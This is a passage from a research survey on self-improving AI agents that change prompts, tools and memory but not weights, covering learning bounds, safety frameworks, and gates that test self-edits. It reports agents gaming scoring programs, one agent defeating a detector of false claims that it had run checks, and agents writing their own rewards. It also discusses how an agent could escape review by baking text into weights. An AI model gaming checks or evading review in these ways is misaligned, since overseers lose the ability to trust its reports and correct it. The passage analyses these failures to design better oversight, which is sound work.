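If there is such a K, a standard theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every rule in G on the examples lies within

c √((K + ln(1/δ)) / m)

of its true error rate, where c is a constant. Because this holds for all the rules at once, the agent may pick whichever did best on the examples and lose at most twice that margin, whatever route it took to get there. If there is no such K, then for any number of examples there is a far larger set of cases on which G can produce every pattern. The examples say nothing about the answers to the other cases, so some pattern will defeat any method of learning.

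The theorem covers every version the agent could become, so testing each version's capacity separately is not enough. At any moment the ticket agent follows a single rule, and a class with one rule has a capacity of zero. But if a series of edits could lead the agent to any rule, G has unlimited capacity. Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that separates points with a polynomial and raises the degree by one whenever this improves its own measure of success. The polynomials of any one degree have finite capacity, but without a cap on the degree, all the polynomials the learner could reach have unlimited capacity together.

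Weights do not appear in the condition. Fixing them helps indirectly, because with a fixed model the rules depend on C, and a limited C can take only a limited number of forms. The following illustration, which is not from the paper, shows what such a limit is worth. Suppose that the agent can change only a prompt of at most 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000, and that the model always gives its most probable answer. Each prompt then yields one rule. If H is the set of these rules, it has at most about 100,000^1,000 members, so at this upper limit

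ln|H| ≈ 1,000 × ln 100,000 ≈ 11,513

Suppose also that some prompt classifies every ticket correctly, and that the agent finds a prompt with no mistakes on m examples. A prompt whose true error rate exceeds ε gets all m examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The probability that any such prompt slips through is at most |H| e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

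m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires (11,513 + 3) / 0.05, or about 230,000 examples. A company that labels 200 tickets a day would need more than three years to collect them. If no prompt is perfect, the corresponding bound divides by ε² and requires about nine million examples.

The class is bounded, as the theorem requires, but the guarantee is useless in practice because it covers every possible sequence of tokens, nearly all of them gibberish that no agent would write. Prompts often work well after far fewer examples than the bound requires. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning regularly does better than such worst-case bounds predict. Operators who count on this are relying on experience with similar models and tasks, not on the theorem.

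Most of the 230,000 examples are needed because any of those prompts could be chosen. If someone settles on one prompt before seeing the test, ln|H| is zero, and about 60 examples without an error are enough for the same ε and δ. Testing one finished proposal on fresh cases can therefore be practical even when a guarantee for all possible proposals is not. Wang and colleagues derive a gate that requires both a measured improvement and a cap on capacity, and warn that its guarantee no longer holds if the agent is allowed to loosen the gate.

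If the agent's memory can grow without limit, even the bound disappears. An agent with a lookup tool could store the answer to every ticket it has seen. For any number of tickets and any answers to them, some memory file would reproduce those answers, so the VC dimension is infinite. New tools also remove the bound if nobody limits their number and length, or if they draw on outside data that keeps growing. Together, the two theories imply that growth in C may raise the quality an agent can reach but makes its past test results less predictive of what it will do next.

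The theorem assumes independent examples from a source that never changes. A support desk doesn't meet these assumptions, because each product release brings new complaints and the agent's replies affect what customers write next. The proofs also cover only one kind of modification at a time. An agent that edits its prompts, tools and memory together needs one cap on everything the combined edits can produce, and Wang and colleagues describe computing such a cap as an open problem.

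An agent with low capacity can still be dangerous. An agent that can switch between just two policies has a capacity of at most 1, even if one policy only labels tickets and the other also emails the customer list to a stranger. The theorem implies that a modest number of tests can estimate each policy's score. But if the tests score only the labels, and the second policy labels tickets correctly, the agent could pass every test while sending out the list.

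### Context as a change to the weights

Both theories treat W and C as separate things. The equivalence that Dherin and colleagues proved complicates this separation. For a line in the ticket agent's prompt, let a be the attention layer's output without the line and a + δ its output with it (δ here is a change in these numbers, not a probability). The matching change in the weights is then

ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

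provided that a is not zero. The proof is short. The network after the attention layer begins by multiplying its input by W, and aᵀa equals ‖a‖², so

(W + ΔW) a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ)

The rest of the network receives the same numbers in both cases and must produce the same output.

ΔW has rank one, which means it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. This is the simplest form a change to a table of weights can take, and Dherin and colleagues show that no smaller change satisfies the equation. But the formula puts no limit on δ, so the effect can still be large enough for one line of text to reverse a decision.

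A small example shows why ΔW depends on the input. Suppose a block has a single weight of 3, and the new line raises its input from 2 to 2.5 for one ticket and from 4 to 4.2 for another. To match the line's effect without the line, the weight would have to be 3.75 for the first ticket and 3.15 for the second, so no single value works for both. In general, no fixed set of new weights exactly reproduces the effect of a piece of text, and a model writing a long answer would need a different ΔW for every token.

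Actual transformer blocks add their input back to their output, so the equivalence also requires adjusting a list of constants in each block. Dherin and colleagues prove this version for any number of stacked blocks. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, which means finding a straight-line relationship in data, the two computations differed by about one millionth. Innocenti and Achour also find rank-one changes in their more general setting, but leave models trained on language to future work.

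The identity holds for any weights, including random ones in an untrained network, so it cannot by itself show that a model learns from its context. To test whether it does, Dherin and colleagues compared the implied weight changes with those from fine-tuning on the same linear regression examples. Both lowered the error in similar ways, and the changes pointed in similar directions. This is better evidence that context can act like training, although linear regression is very different from rewriting an agent's instructions.

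The theorem also shows only that, for a given input, every text corresponds to some weight change, and not that every weight change corresponds to some text. Fine-tuning may produce behaviour that no prompt can, so the result is compatible with W limiting what prompts can achieve.

The restriction limits where an agent stores its changes, but not how strongly they affect its behaviour. The storage location still matters for review and reversal. When an operator deletes a line of text, the matching ΔW disappears from every layer at the next call, whereas a weight update stays in force until someone restores the old weights.

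Dherin and colleagues also describe a way to turn context into a fixed weight change. They computed the implied change for up to 100 different inputs and fitted a single change to all of them, which they call a "thought patch". In a one-layer transformer on regression tasks, the patch came close to the effect of the context even on new inputs. An agent that saved such a patch into its model and deleted the original text might behave almost as before, but it would have broken the restriction on weight updates and removed the only version its reviewers could read.

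### Which changes trigger a new assessment

An auditor who checks only whether the weights have changed will catch an agent that trains itself during use but miss one that rewrites its tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore compared three developers' safety frameworks and found that all three account for scaffolds in model testing. Google DeepMind's framework calls for appropriate scaffolding, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for the best scaffolds available at the time.

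The weak point is the timing of retests. By this account, Google DeepMind retests after a round of post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training. For Anthropic, the researchers quote a trigger of either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that also counts more efficient methods, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. If an agent rewrote a scaffold between two such events, the change would not trigger a retest.

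Other descriptions of Anthropic's rules differ. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has a section on Risk Reports with rules on their timing and on external review. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the policy's version 3.0, describes regular reports, plus a published discussion whenever a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report. In both, the trigger for an assessment outside the regular schedule is a change in the model. Regular reports could also cover a rewritten scaffold, but possibly months after the agent started using it.

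OpenAI's framework goes further and, according to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, also covers any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. A new scaffold could therefore trigger an assessment without any training. But whether an increase is substantial is a matter of judgement, and the comparison is with the most capable existing systems, so a ticket agent that doubled its own abilities would still fall far short. These frameworks also bind only model developers, not customers who build self-improving agents on top of their models.

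OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that scaffolds make their test results uncertain. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in use, and Anthropic says evaluators cannot yet predict how large a safety margin should be. If an agent can extend its own capabilities, any margin set during testing may be too small.

Under Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. Article 15(4) requires developers of such systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

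Neither article requires weight updates for a system to count as learning. An agent that ranks job applicants, normally a high-risk use, could plausibly fall under both if it learns by rewriting its own notes. A biased note would affect its rankings, and the agent might then use those rankings as evidence for its next note.

Much depends on how precisely a provider has to describe the permitted changes. "The agent may revise its instructions" would cover almost anything. Wang and colleagues' gate requires designers to fix the set of reachable rules before they see the validation results. A list of editable files, with a maximum length for each and a fixed set of tools, would come closer to meeting that requirement. Auditors could also use the list to decide when a fresh assessment is needed. Changes to wording within the limits could go through the gate, while a new tool, a new permission,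 a larger memory or a rewritten control loop would have to be reassessed.

Such a trigger works only if someone records what the scaffold contains. Inspect, open evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, keeps an agent's tools and workflow in versioned files. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that Inspect does not record whether the agent expanded what it could do during a task.

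## Systems that test and record an agent's changes

Some systems apply this restriction much more strictly than others. The loosest let an agent store any line of reasoning that led to a success. The strictest let it change only a few policy settings and require a person to approve any change that relaxes them. Systems in between test changes before accepting them, but differ in what they test, how they account for chance and the resources they need to run.

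### Keeping whatever worked

*Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that runs continuously in a web browser and sets many of its own goals. An update begins when the agent's success rate drops. The software checks the drop against a list of the agent's abilities and drafts a goal, such as mastering an unfamiliar programming interface. The base model then writes several plans in parallel. A second language model, called the guardian, checks each step for logic and safety, removes unsound steps and attaches corrections to steps with minor faults. The agent carries out the most promising plan. If the plan succeeds, the agent stores the goal, the situation, its reasoning and the outcome, and retrieves this record when a similar task comes up.

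In one case, the agent learned that a simulated user was stressed and had been idle for an hour. It opened a breathing exercise, started it and waited three minutes. When the same signs reappeared, it repeated the stored steps without new reasoning.

The only test those steps had passed was that they had worked. Sophia does not check whether they suit a user who is stressed for a different reason, or whether a new record crowds out a better one. Its guardian judges plans before the agent acts on them, but does not test how a stored record affects later tasks.

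The agent's protected core is a five-sentence creed. The agent cannot change the creed, but it decides what counts as honouring it. Its top layer compares each action with the creed and then writes a reward in plain language. After the breathing exercise, it wrote, "I honoured Creed by proactively addressing the user's stress", and raised a setting to give caring for the user more priority.

Sun and colleagues ran Sophia for 36 hours in an offline browser. Its first-attempt success rate on tasks of more than eight steps rose from 20% to 60%, and it used about 80% fewer reasoning steps on a recurring type of problem. During six hours without user commands, it carried out 13 tasks it had set itself, such as reading documentation and reorganising its memory. The researchers call the experiment exploratory and small-scale. They did not remove components one at a time to see which mattered, or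 compare Sophia with other designs. They also give percentages without the number of tasks, so the rise from 20% to 60% could mean going from one success to three on only five tasks.

The researchers kept the weights fixed throughout the trial to avoid catastrophic forgetting and let the agent adapt quickly, not to limit what it could become. Their general design includes an optional formula for training the reasoning model's weights towards a higher total reward. An operator who switched this option on would be training the agent partly on rewards that it writes for itself.

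### A gate around the editable part

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that looks for solutions a program can check, such as smaller circuits for quantum computers. Its software has an editable part, called the genome, and a protected core, called the kernel. The genome contains prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons, and the instructions for the model that proposes edits to the genome. The kernel contains the scoring programs, the gate, the spending limits and the history of earlier versions.

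A cycle begins when the kernel selects a version of the genome to improve. The proposing model reads the records of recent runs, looks for weaknesses and writes one edit. It adds a statement of the evidence, the root cause and the failures that it expects the edit to fix. The kernel then checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and leaves every kernel file identical to the last byte. An edit that passes goes on to tests with two sets of tasks, the held-in tasks, which the agent may learn from, and the held-out tasks. If C is the current version and C′ the edited one, the kernel requires

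score(C′) ≥ score(C) − 0.03 on both sets, and cost(C′) ≤ 1.5 × cost(C)

An edit that raises the score by more than 0.3 waits for a person to review it, because such a jump may come from a leaked answer or a flaw in the scoring. The kernel also compares the predicted fixes with the measured results. If a proposing model's predictions keep failing, the kernel uses that model less often.

As an example of how these rules work, suppose the ticket agent proposes a tool that fetches a customer's last ten logins, and a prompt line telling the agent to use the tool whenever a ticket mentions an account. The scores and costs below are invented.

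| Check | Current version | Limit for the edit | Edited version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | – | 12, all in the genome | 3, all in the genome | Pass |
| Held-in score | 0.80 | At least 0.77 | 0.86 | Pass |
| Held-out score | 0.78 | At least 0.75 | 0.76 | Pass |
| Cost per ticket | 2.0 cents | At most 3.0 cents | 2.8 cents | Pass |
| Largest gain | – | Review above 0.3 | 0.06 | No review |

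The gate accepts the edit even though the agent did slightly worse on the tickets it could not learn from. The 0.03 margin allows for chance variation in scores, but it also allows small real losses. Because the kernel compares each edit with the current version, those losses can add up. Ten accepted edits that each lower the held-out score by 0.02 would take it from 0.78 to 0.58. Cost increases can also compound, and five edits that each use the full cost allowance would make the agent 7.6 times as expensive. An operator could prevent both problems by also comparing every edit with a fixed early version.

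Ganesan reports only one edit that went through this grading. It added four lessons that the system had drawn from 16 research runs, one of which told the agent to list the approaches that earlier notes had tried and pick a new one. With the lessons, the held-in score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the kernel rejected the edit because it raised the cost from $2.72 to $5.50, 2.02 times that of the current version. The original genome therefore produced all of the system's discoveries, and Ganesan concludes there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

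The test could hardly have shown that the lessons were useful. The lessons came from research problems in mathematics and machine learning, but the gate used five ordinary programming tasks, such as reading a data file and packing items into bins, and ran each one once. The current version already had a perfect score on the held-out tasks, so those tasks could show a decline but not an improvement.

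The changes that mattered most did not go through the gate. After watching the agent fail, the operator rewrote its list of search strategies for mathematical problems by hand, and the next session produced one of the system's four advances on open problems in quantum information. The gate's records contain only one rejected edit, so an auditor who read nothing else would conclude that the system had not changed.

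### Protecting what already worked

A rule can fix the failure that prompted it and cause another one elsewhere. The ticket agent's rule about unrecognised changes fixed how it handled the stolen account, but made it mishandle complaints about the redesigned app. A test that used only the stolen account would miss the new failure.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate to catch such rules. After each turn, a scoring service rates the agent's progress between 0 and 1. It issues a warning if ten ratings pass without a gain while the best score is still below 0.5, or if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best. If further measures confirm a specific error, such as a wrong tool call, the software saves the case. The agent reads the warning and writes a rule to prevent the failure. The software then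 reruns up to three saved failures and up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions that scored above the threshold on at least some measures. If Δ is the change in a score between the original run and the rerun, the rule becomes permanent only if

Δ ≥ 0.05 on the target measure for at least one failure, and Δ > −0.05 on every measure for every case

For each rule it keeps, the software records the case, the measure and the improvement that justified the decision. It also periodically retests all active rules together, since rules that work separately may conflict. However, a new rule affects the agent's behaviour during testing, so a bad one can do damage before the software rejects it.

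The researchers ran the same agents with and without the harness in 16 pairs of runs across three benchmarks and four models. The harness rejected 1,062 of the 2,306 rules the agents proposed. It based 383 of these rejections on reruns of saved cases. In 211 of the 383, or 55%, the rule had improved the failure it was written for but made a protected case worse. A harness that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211 rules.

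This is the most direct evidence that a gate needs to test old successes as well as new fixes, but the 55% is hard to interpret. Many harmful rules probably passed, because each test has only two protected cases and the software does not choose them for their relevance to the rule. Some harmless rules probably failed too, because five cases with four measures each give 20 scores that could drop at random. If each had a 3% chance of a random drop of 0.05 and they were independent, a harmless rule would fail 46% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often reruns give the same verdict. However, some drops were too large to dismiss easily as random, including one of 0.60 in task completion.

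If the harness cannot rerun old cases, it watches the next three sessions. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes less frequent by at least 0.05, and with no earlier data it assumes that the failure used to happen every time. Suppose that the failure really occurs in half of all sessions and the rule does nothing. The chance that at least one of three sessions is free of it is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

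so the useless rule would pass seven times out of eight. This weaker test also has no protected cases. It was the only one available on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the harness did not reject a single rule in its four runs there.

Agents with the harness had a higher average task score in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically significant by the researchers' own test. The agents without the harness also learned no rules, so the comparison cannot separate the value of the gate from the value of the rules. The researchers did not run the third group needed to separate them, in which agents keep every rule they write. The harness raised total costs to 1.72 times those of the plain agents, and runs took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

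In one set of runs, rules that had each passed the gate appeared to hurt performance when combined. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, one agent began 0.017 ahead of its counterpart without the harness and ended 0.016 behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The check on the whole rule set looks for drops of at least 0.05 in saved cases. It did not prevent this decline, which was smaller and spread over many tasks.

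### How chance lets bad edits through

A gate compares measured scores, and measured scores vary by chance. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its tasks and the gate runs n of them, the typical distance between the measured and the true success rate is the standard error. For 50 tasks and 60% success, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07

That is more than twice a margin of 0.03. A gate also compares two scores, and if each version runs on a separate set of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the scores is about 0.10.

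With a standard error of 0.10, an edit that lowers the true success rate from 60% to 50% still passes a 0.03 margin about 24% of the time. If the agent proposes ten edits this bad, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%. An improvement loop that keeps proposing edits until one passes will therefore eventually accept a harmful edit by chance, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

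Adding tasks would reduce the standard error of the difference, but slowly. The gate would have to run each version on more than 2,000 tasks to bring it down to 0.015, half the margin.

It is cheaper to give both versions the same tasks and compare them task by task. Some tasks are harder than others, and a version that happens to draw the hard ones looks worse than it is. Using the same tasks for both removes this source of noise. If the versions disagree on a share q of the tasks and their average difference is d, the standard error of the difference becomes

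SE = √((q − d²) / n)

Suppose the bad edit breaks 12% of the tasks and fixes 2%, so q is 0.14 and d is −0.10. The standard error falls to about 0.05, and the edit now passes about 8% of the time. But if ten such edits are each tested on 50 fresh tasks, there is still a 57% chance that at least one passes.

A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and pairing does not remove this randomness. Infinity Machine tests both versions on the same five tasks but runs each task only once, so Ganesan describes the measured gain of 0.017 as within noise.

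### A budget for mistakes

Operators often look at results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. An ordinary statistical test is valid only if they decide in advance when to look. If they check a test with a 5% false positive rate at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, that rate rises to about 19%. A self-improving agent makes this worse because it can keep making edits indefinitely, so the number of tests has no limit.

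*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), from a group at the bank JP Morgan Chase, describes a gate designed for both problems. It builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that replaced the proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test. The gate calculates a lower limit for the edit's true average gain and updates it as results arrive. In an anytime-valid test, the probability that this limit ever exceeds the true gain is at most a chosen value δ. Operators can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop the test at any time.

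To deal with the unlimited number of edits, the gate divides a total error budget δ_0 among them. The k-th full test receives

δ_k = δ_0 / (Z k log²(k + 1))

where Z is a constant that makes all the shares, however many there are, add up to δ_0. With a budget of 5%, the first test may go wrong with a probability of about 0.031, the second with 0.006 and the tenth with 0.0003. The probability that the gate ever accepts an edit that is worse than its tolerance allows then stays below 5%, provided that the assumptions behind each test hold.

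In this design, the frozen model proposes a change to one of three things: its limit on steps, the point at which it must stop exploring and start editing, or its guidance on strategy. The gate first tries the change on a task that the agent is known to be able to solve, and drops it if it shows no promise there. It then runs the old and new versions side by side on the same tasks, with the same random seeds and in separate copies of the files. The new version replaces the old one only if

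L_δk(R_new − R_old) − ε · W_1(R_new, R_old) ≥ −tolerance

R is the score on each task, and L_δk is the lower limit on the average gain. W_1 measures how far the new version's scores as a whole have moved from the old version's. The gate subtracts this term because an agent that changes its behaviour also changes the situations it will meet, and ε estimates how strongly it does so. If the evidence isn't strong enough, the gate keeps the old version and records that it found no solution. Each decision goes into a log with the part of the error budget it used, and this log entry is the certificate mentioned in the paper's title.

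The guarantee is expensive. A simple textbook bound, which allows only one look at the results, puts the lower limit at

measured gain − √(2 ln(1/δ_k) / n)

With 50 tasks, this method subtracts 0.37 from the measured gain in the first test and 0.58 in the tenth. Better methods subtract less because they use the fact that two versions of an agent usually get the same result on a task, but the gate still becomes harder to pass with every test. The researchers accept that the gate favours safety over progress and may block changes indefinitely.

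*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* combines statistical methods that each have published proofs, but nobody has proved that the combination stays valid when the agent under test writes the proposals and its edits change the conditions of the test. The correction for changed conditions works only if ε is known, and an operator has no obvious way of finding it. The researchers left this gate out of their live coding runs because it took too long, so those runs don't show how well it would stop bad edits in practice.

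### Letting the agent only tighten its rules

Designers can also limit how much harm an edit could do, since a gate might let a bad one through. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) presents a runtime called Antaḥkaraṇa in which the agent can propose changes only to policy rules, such as a risk threshold or a list of blocked actions. The format for proposals has no terms for the tests, the limits or the program that checks permissions, so the agent cannot write a proposal to change them. Infinity Machine, by contrast, has to inspect each edit for forbidden files.

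This system gives every action a risk score and sends a notification when the score is above a threshold. In the researchers' demonstration, the system found evidence of near misses and proposed lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 so that more actions would trigger a notification. A fixed program classified the change as tighter by comparing the two numbers, without relying on the proposal's own description. It then tested the new threshold against a collection of attacks and a set of recorded cases. The software also compared the predicted effect with the measured one, and would have closed the proposal if they had not matched. The change passed and took effect automatically, but raising the threshold back to 0.80 would have required a person's approval.

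The developers test their own work in a similar way, writing the tests for each new capability before building it and running all 122 tests on every change. The agent's proposals are therefore judged by standards it had no part in choosing.

They also checked that no action can take place without a single-use permission. They listed all 291 states that a simplified model of the system can reach and found no way around the permission check. Then they broke the model to test their checking program, which found a forbidden action four steps from the start. This is good evidence about the permission logic within the simplified model, but it does not cover the learned component that produces the risk scores. If that component rates a harmful action as harmless, the system will issue a valid permission for it.

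The rule against loosening depends on the agent's changes being simple. A program can check that 0.59 is a stricter threshold than 0.80, but not whether a rewritten paragraph of instructions is stricter than the old one. When the ticket agent sends more complaints to Security, for example, it is more cautious about stolen accounts, but reports of real break-ins may wait longer behind complaints about the redesign. Designers can guarantee that the agent won't loosen thresholds or blocked actions, but they can't guarantee the same for most of the prompts, memory and code that make up C.

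An agent that is allowed to lower its threshold for notifying people but never raise it could end up notifying them of almost every action, and people who receive hundreds of notifications a day stop reading them. The system stays useful only if someone regularly reviews proposals to loosen the rules.

### Who controls the judge

An agent can weaken any test it controls. Ren and colleagues therefore argue that designers should expect the agent to learn to exploit any critic inside an improvement loop, and should separate the critic from the part that proposes changes. An agent that both proposes and accepts its own changes ends up confirming its own judgement. Sophia comes close to this arrangement, because its top layer sets the goals, interprets the creed and writes the rewards.

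Preventing agents from editing the programs that score them is necessary but not enough. The search agents in Infinity Machine could not change their scoring programs, yet they exploited weaknesses in them four times. One task was to build a neural network that adds ten-digit numbers using as few adjustable parameters as possible. Within two and a half minutes, an agent reduced the count from five to one by writing the other four into the program as constants. In a search for planets, another agent noted that the scoring program set no limit on the credit for isolated dips in a star's light, and submitted 240 of them.

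These agents gamed the scores of research results, not of edits to themselves, but an agent has the same incentive when it can see the scores its self-edits receive. Ganesan found that scoring the results on data the agents could not see, and testing the scoring programs beforehand on answers known to be right or wrong, stopped the gaming, while better instructions did not. Reading the agents' notes also helped, because in two of the four cases the agents had described the exploit in their notes or messages before the operator noticed it in the scores.

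Agents that check each other's work can still miss the same mistake. In another mode of Infinity Machine, one agent chooses a research problem and writes the scoring program, a second attacks that program with invalid solutions, and a third checks the final result without seeing the program. In the first trial, the second agent discovered that the first had used an outdated record of 215, when the best known result was 223. In another trial, the agents looked for a shorter procedure for sorting 31 numbers, where the record was 180 steps. The first agent had entered the scoring range backwards, so a record-breaking solution with 179 steps would have scored lower than the existing one. The program correctly rejected all 23 invalid solutions that the second agent tried, but nobody had tested whether a better solution received a higher score, and the second agent read the range as the first had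 intended it. The error did no harm because no agent found a shorter procedure.

A judge that never changes also becomes outdated. When Infinity Machine redesigned part of a computer chip, a design earned the maximum score once it used half as much energy as the original. The first two agents each achieved this on their first attempt, so later agents could not score higher, and one returned the existing design unchanged. The operator had to stop the session and extend the scale.

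As a compromise, Ren and colleagues suggest letting the critic change, but only by becoming stricter, for example through additional tests, and only with a record that people can audit. This suits the problem of gaming, because the operator of Infinity Machine repaired all four exploited scoring programs by making them stricter. It does not help with a judge that is wrong in the other direction, and additional tests would not have corrected the reversed scoring range. While developing their harness, Tayebati and colleagues found that their scoring model was penalising agents for using the harness's own tools, and had given 31 undeserved scores of zero in the sample they examined. They fixed this by telling the model to treat those tools as neutral, which made it more lenient.

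The ticket agent would have the same problem if its company opened a fifth queue for refunds. Its critic rejects any label outside the original four, and if the critic could only become stricter, it would always reject the correct label for refund tickets. The agent can safely suggest that the critic accept the new queue, as long as a person makes the change and the agent's later edits still have to pass the old tests that remain valid.

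## Benchmark results with and without weight updates

A gate is worth building only if changes to the runtime policy improve an agent enough to matter. Designers also need to know what they give up by leaving the weights alone. Let S(W, C) be an agent's average score on held-out tasks. Suppose that self-improvement within the restriction turns C into C′, while a process that may also train the model ends at W′ and C″. Then

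gain from runtime changes = S(W, C′) − S(W, C)

price of the restriction = S(W′, C″) − S(W, C′)

The price means little unless both processes had the same budget, feedback and tasks, and published comparisons rarely meet all three conditions.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some of the largest gains with fixed weights come from coding agents that can edit most of their own scaffold. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. It starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of variants. In each round, an agent from the archive studies a failure and edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. A version that can still edit code may join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because later edits may build on it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model, the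 share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, agents using the smaller o3-mini improved from 14.2% to 30.7%.

One run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as either of the reduced versions it was meant to beat. Those versions, one in which the original agent wrote every edit and one without the archive, cost about $10,000 each. The better agents also cost more to run than the original, so part of the gain may come from extra computation on each task.

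In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have run checks. One agent raised its score by defeating the program that detected these claims, without fixing the problem. An agent can hack its reward this way without any training if the detector depends on something the agent can edit.

The way researchers report scores can also inflate gains. According to *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026), papers on self-improving coding agents typically report the best score over many rounds, usually on a single set of tasks with none held out. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of itself, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 100 tasks. The standard error is 5 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, a 9-point gain from chance alone. This effect is too small to explain a rise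 of 30 points, but many published gains are below 10.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks gets better at editing itself. This is plausible for a coding agent, because editing itself is programming, but getting better at sorting support tickets doesn't make an agent a better programmer. *Hyperagents* (2026), a paper from Meta, therefore combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that writes the edits into a single, fully editable program. The system keeps the archive, but an agent can also change how it produces later edits. For example, a ticket agent could rewrite its editing instructions so that it groups failures by cause before proposing a rule.

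In this design, the base model stays fixed, but the editable part of C expands to include the improvement procedure. This makes some edits harder for a gate to evaluate. A trial on held-out tasks measures the agent's current performance, which may not change if an edit affects only how the agent writes later edits. The gate can evaluate such an edit only after the new procedure has produced some changes.

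Evidence is mixed on whether improving the method of revising skills helps. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang et al., 2026) evolved both an agent's skills and the method of revising them, using one frozen model in every role. Compared with the same model without skills, held-out accuracy rose by 23.54 points on OfficeQA and 16.09 on SealQA, but by only 1.92 on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. The system also beat a version that evolved only the skills, but these three figures combine the effects of evolving the skills and the revision method, so they do not show how much the latter added.

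In a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) tested the idea under harder conditions, in which the agent met each task only once and had to carry lessons forward to the next. Hu started from Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which collects advice in a growing playbook, and gave the part that writes the playbook its own memory. Neither of two variants reliably improved on ordinary ACE on AppWorld. In a trial with a smaller model, the added memory produced a much longer playbook and worse results.

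### How much the stored text adds

Methods can be compared fairly only if they share a model and a budget. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, rebuilt six existing methods on common models and added their own, RSEA. In RSEA, the agent tries a set of practice tasks and then rewrites a short strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of procedures. The software tests the new text on separate validation tasks and saves it as the best version only if it beats every earlier one. If no text beats an empty one, the agent runs without any.

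On ALFWorld, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and ran each of the 134 test tasks five times. The table also shows results for agents that could retry a failed task after writing a reflection on it, as in *Reflexion*.

| Method | What the agent keeps between tasks | One attempt | With retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Nothing | 64.6% | 76.4% |
| GEPA | One prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
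| AWM | Workflows from successful runs | 65.4% | – |
| ACE | A growing playbook | 66.9% | 76.7% |
| RSEA | Strategy, skills and playbook | 69.3% | 79.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Notes rewritten as it works | 70.7% | – |

RSEA's text raised the score by 4.7 points over the agent that kept nothing. Retries raised it by 11.8 points without a lasting change to C, and adding RSEA's text to the retries raised it by another 3.0 points, which was not statistically significant. More effort on the task at hand helped more than stored lessons, but the agent has to make that effort again on every hard task and has to find out that its first attempt failed.

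The text helped most when it contained a specific fact the agent lacked. In tasks that required examining an object under a lamp, success rose from 6.7% to 26.7% after the agent wrote a skill with the instruction to use the desk lamp first. Success on cleaning tasks fell by 6.5 percentage points.

On three other benchmarks, which tested web research, customer service and online shopping with a 30-billion-parameter model, RSEA did about as well as the agent without stored text. Dynamic Cheatsheet, the best method in the table for single attempts, scored only 0.14 on the shopping benchmark, compared with 0.43 for the agent without stored text. Dynamic Cheatsheet doesn't test its stored text on held-out tasks, so it could keep harmful text. When Nguyen and colleagues removed that test from RSEA, the agent solved all its practice tasks but scored 33 points lower on new ones.

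The paper's conclusion that a strict test makes self-improvement safe from losses goes further than its evidence. The test guarantees only that the saved text did better on the validation tasks, which can happen by luck. The web research benchmark had just 30 test tasks. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a sizeable loss could easily go unnoticed.

A method that tries many texts and keeps the best may help even if the agent learns nothing from its mistakes. Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, measured this effect using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent and a larger model to write its notes. In one condition, the larger model read records of the agent's failures. In the other, it had the same prompts, budget limits and validation scores, but a fixed sentence replaced each record. The test was 2,997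 customer service decisions, such as whether to change an address at once or ask the customer first.

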